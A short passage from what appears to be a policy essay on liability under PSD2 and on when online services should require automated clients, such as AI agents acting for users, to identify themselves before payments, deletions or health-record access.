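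PSD2 divides the loss more fairly. If a customer disputes a payment that a firm started for her, her bank normally has to refund her first and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. The firm has to prove that nothing went wrong on its side. This is practical because the bank knows which firm started the payment. Without client identification, the loss tends to stay with the customer or the service, depending on their contract, and the maker of the faulty agent may never hear about it.

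The best policy therefore depends on the action the client requests. For public or easily reversed actions, a service loses little by admitting unidentified clients and leaving responsibility with the account holder. For payments, deletions and health records, it has good reason to require proof of the client's identity, provided it isn't allowed to reject a client that supplies this proof just for competing with it.
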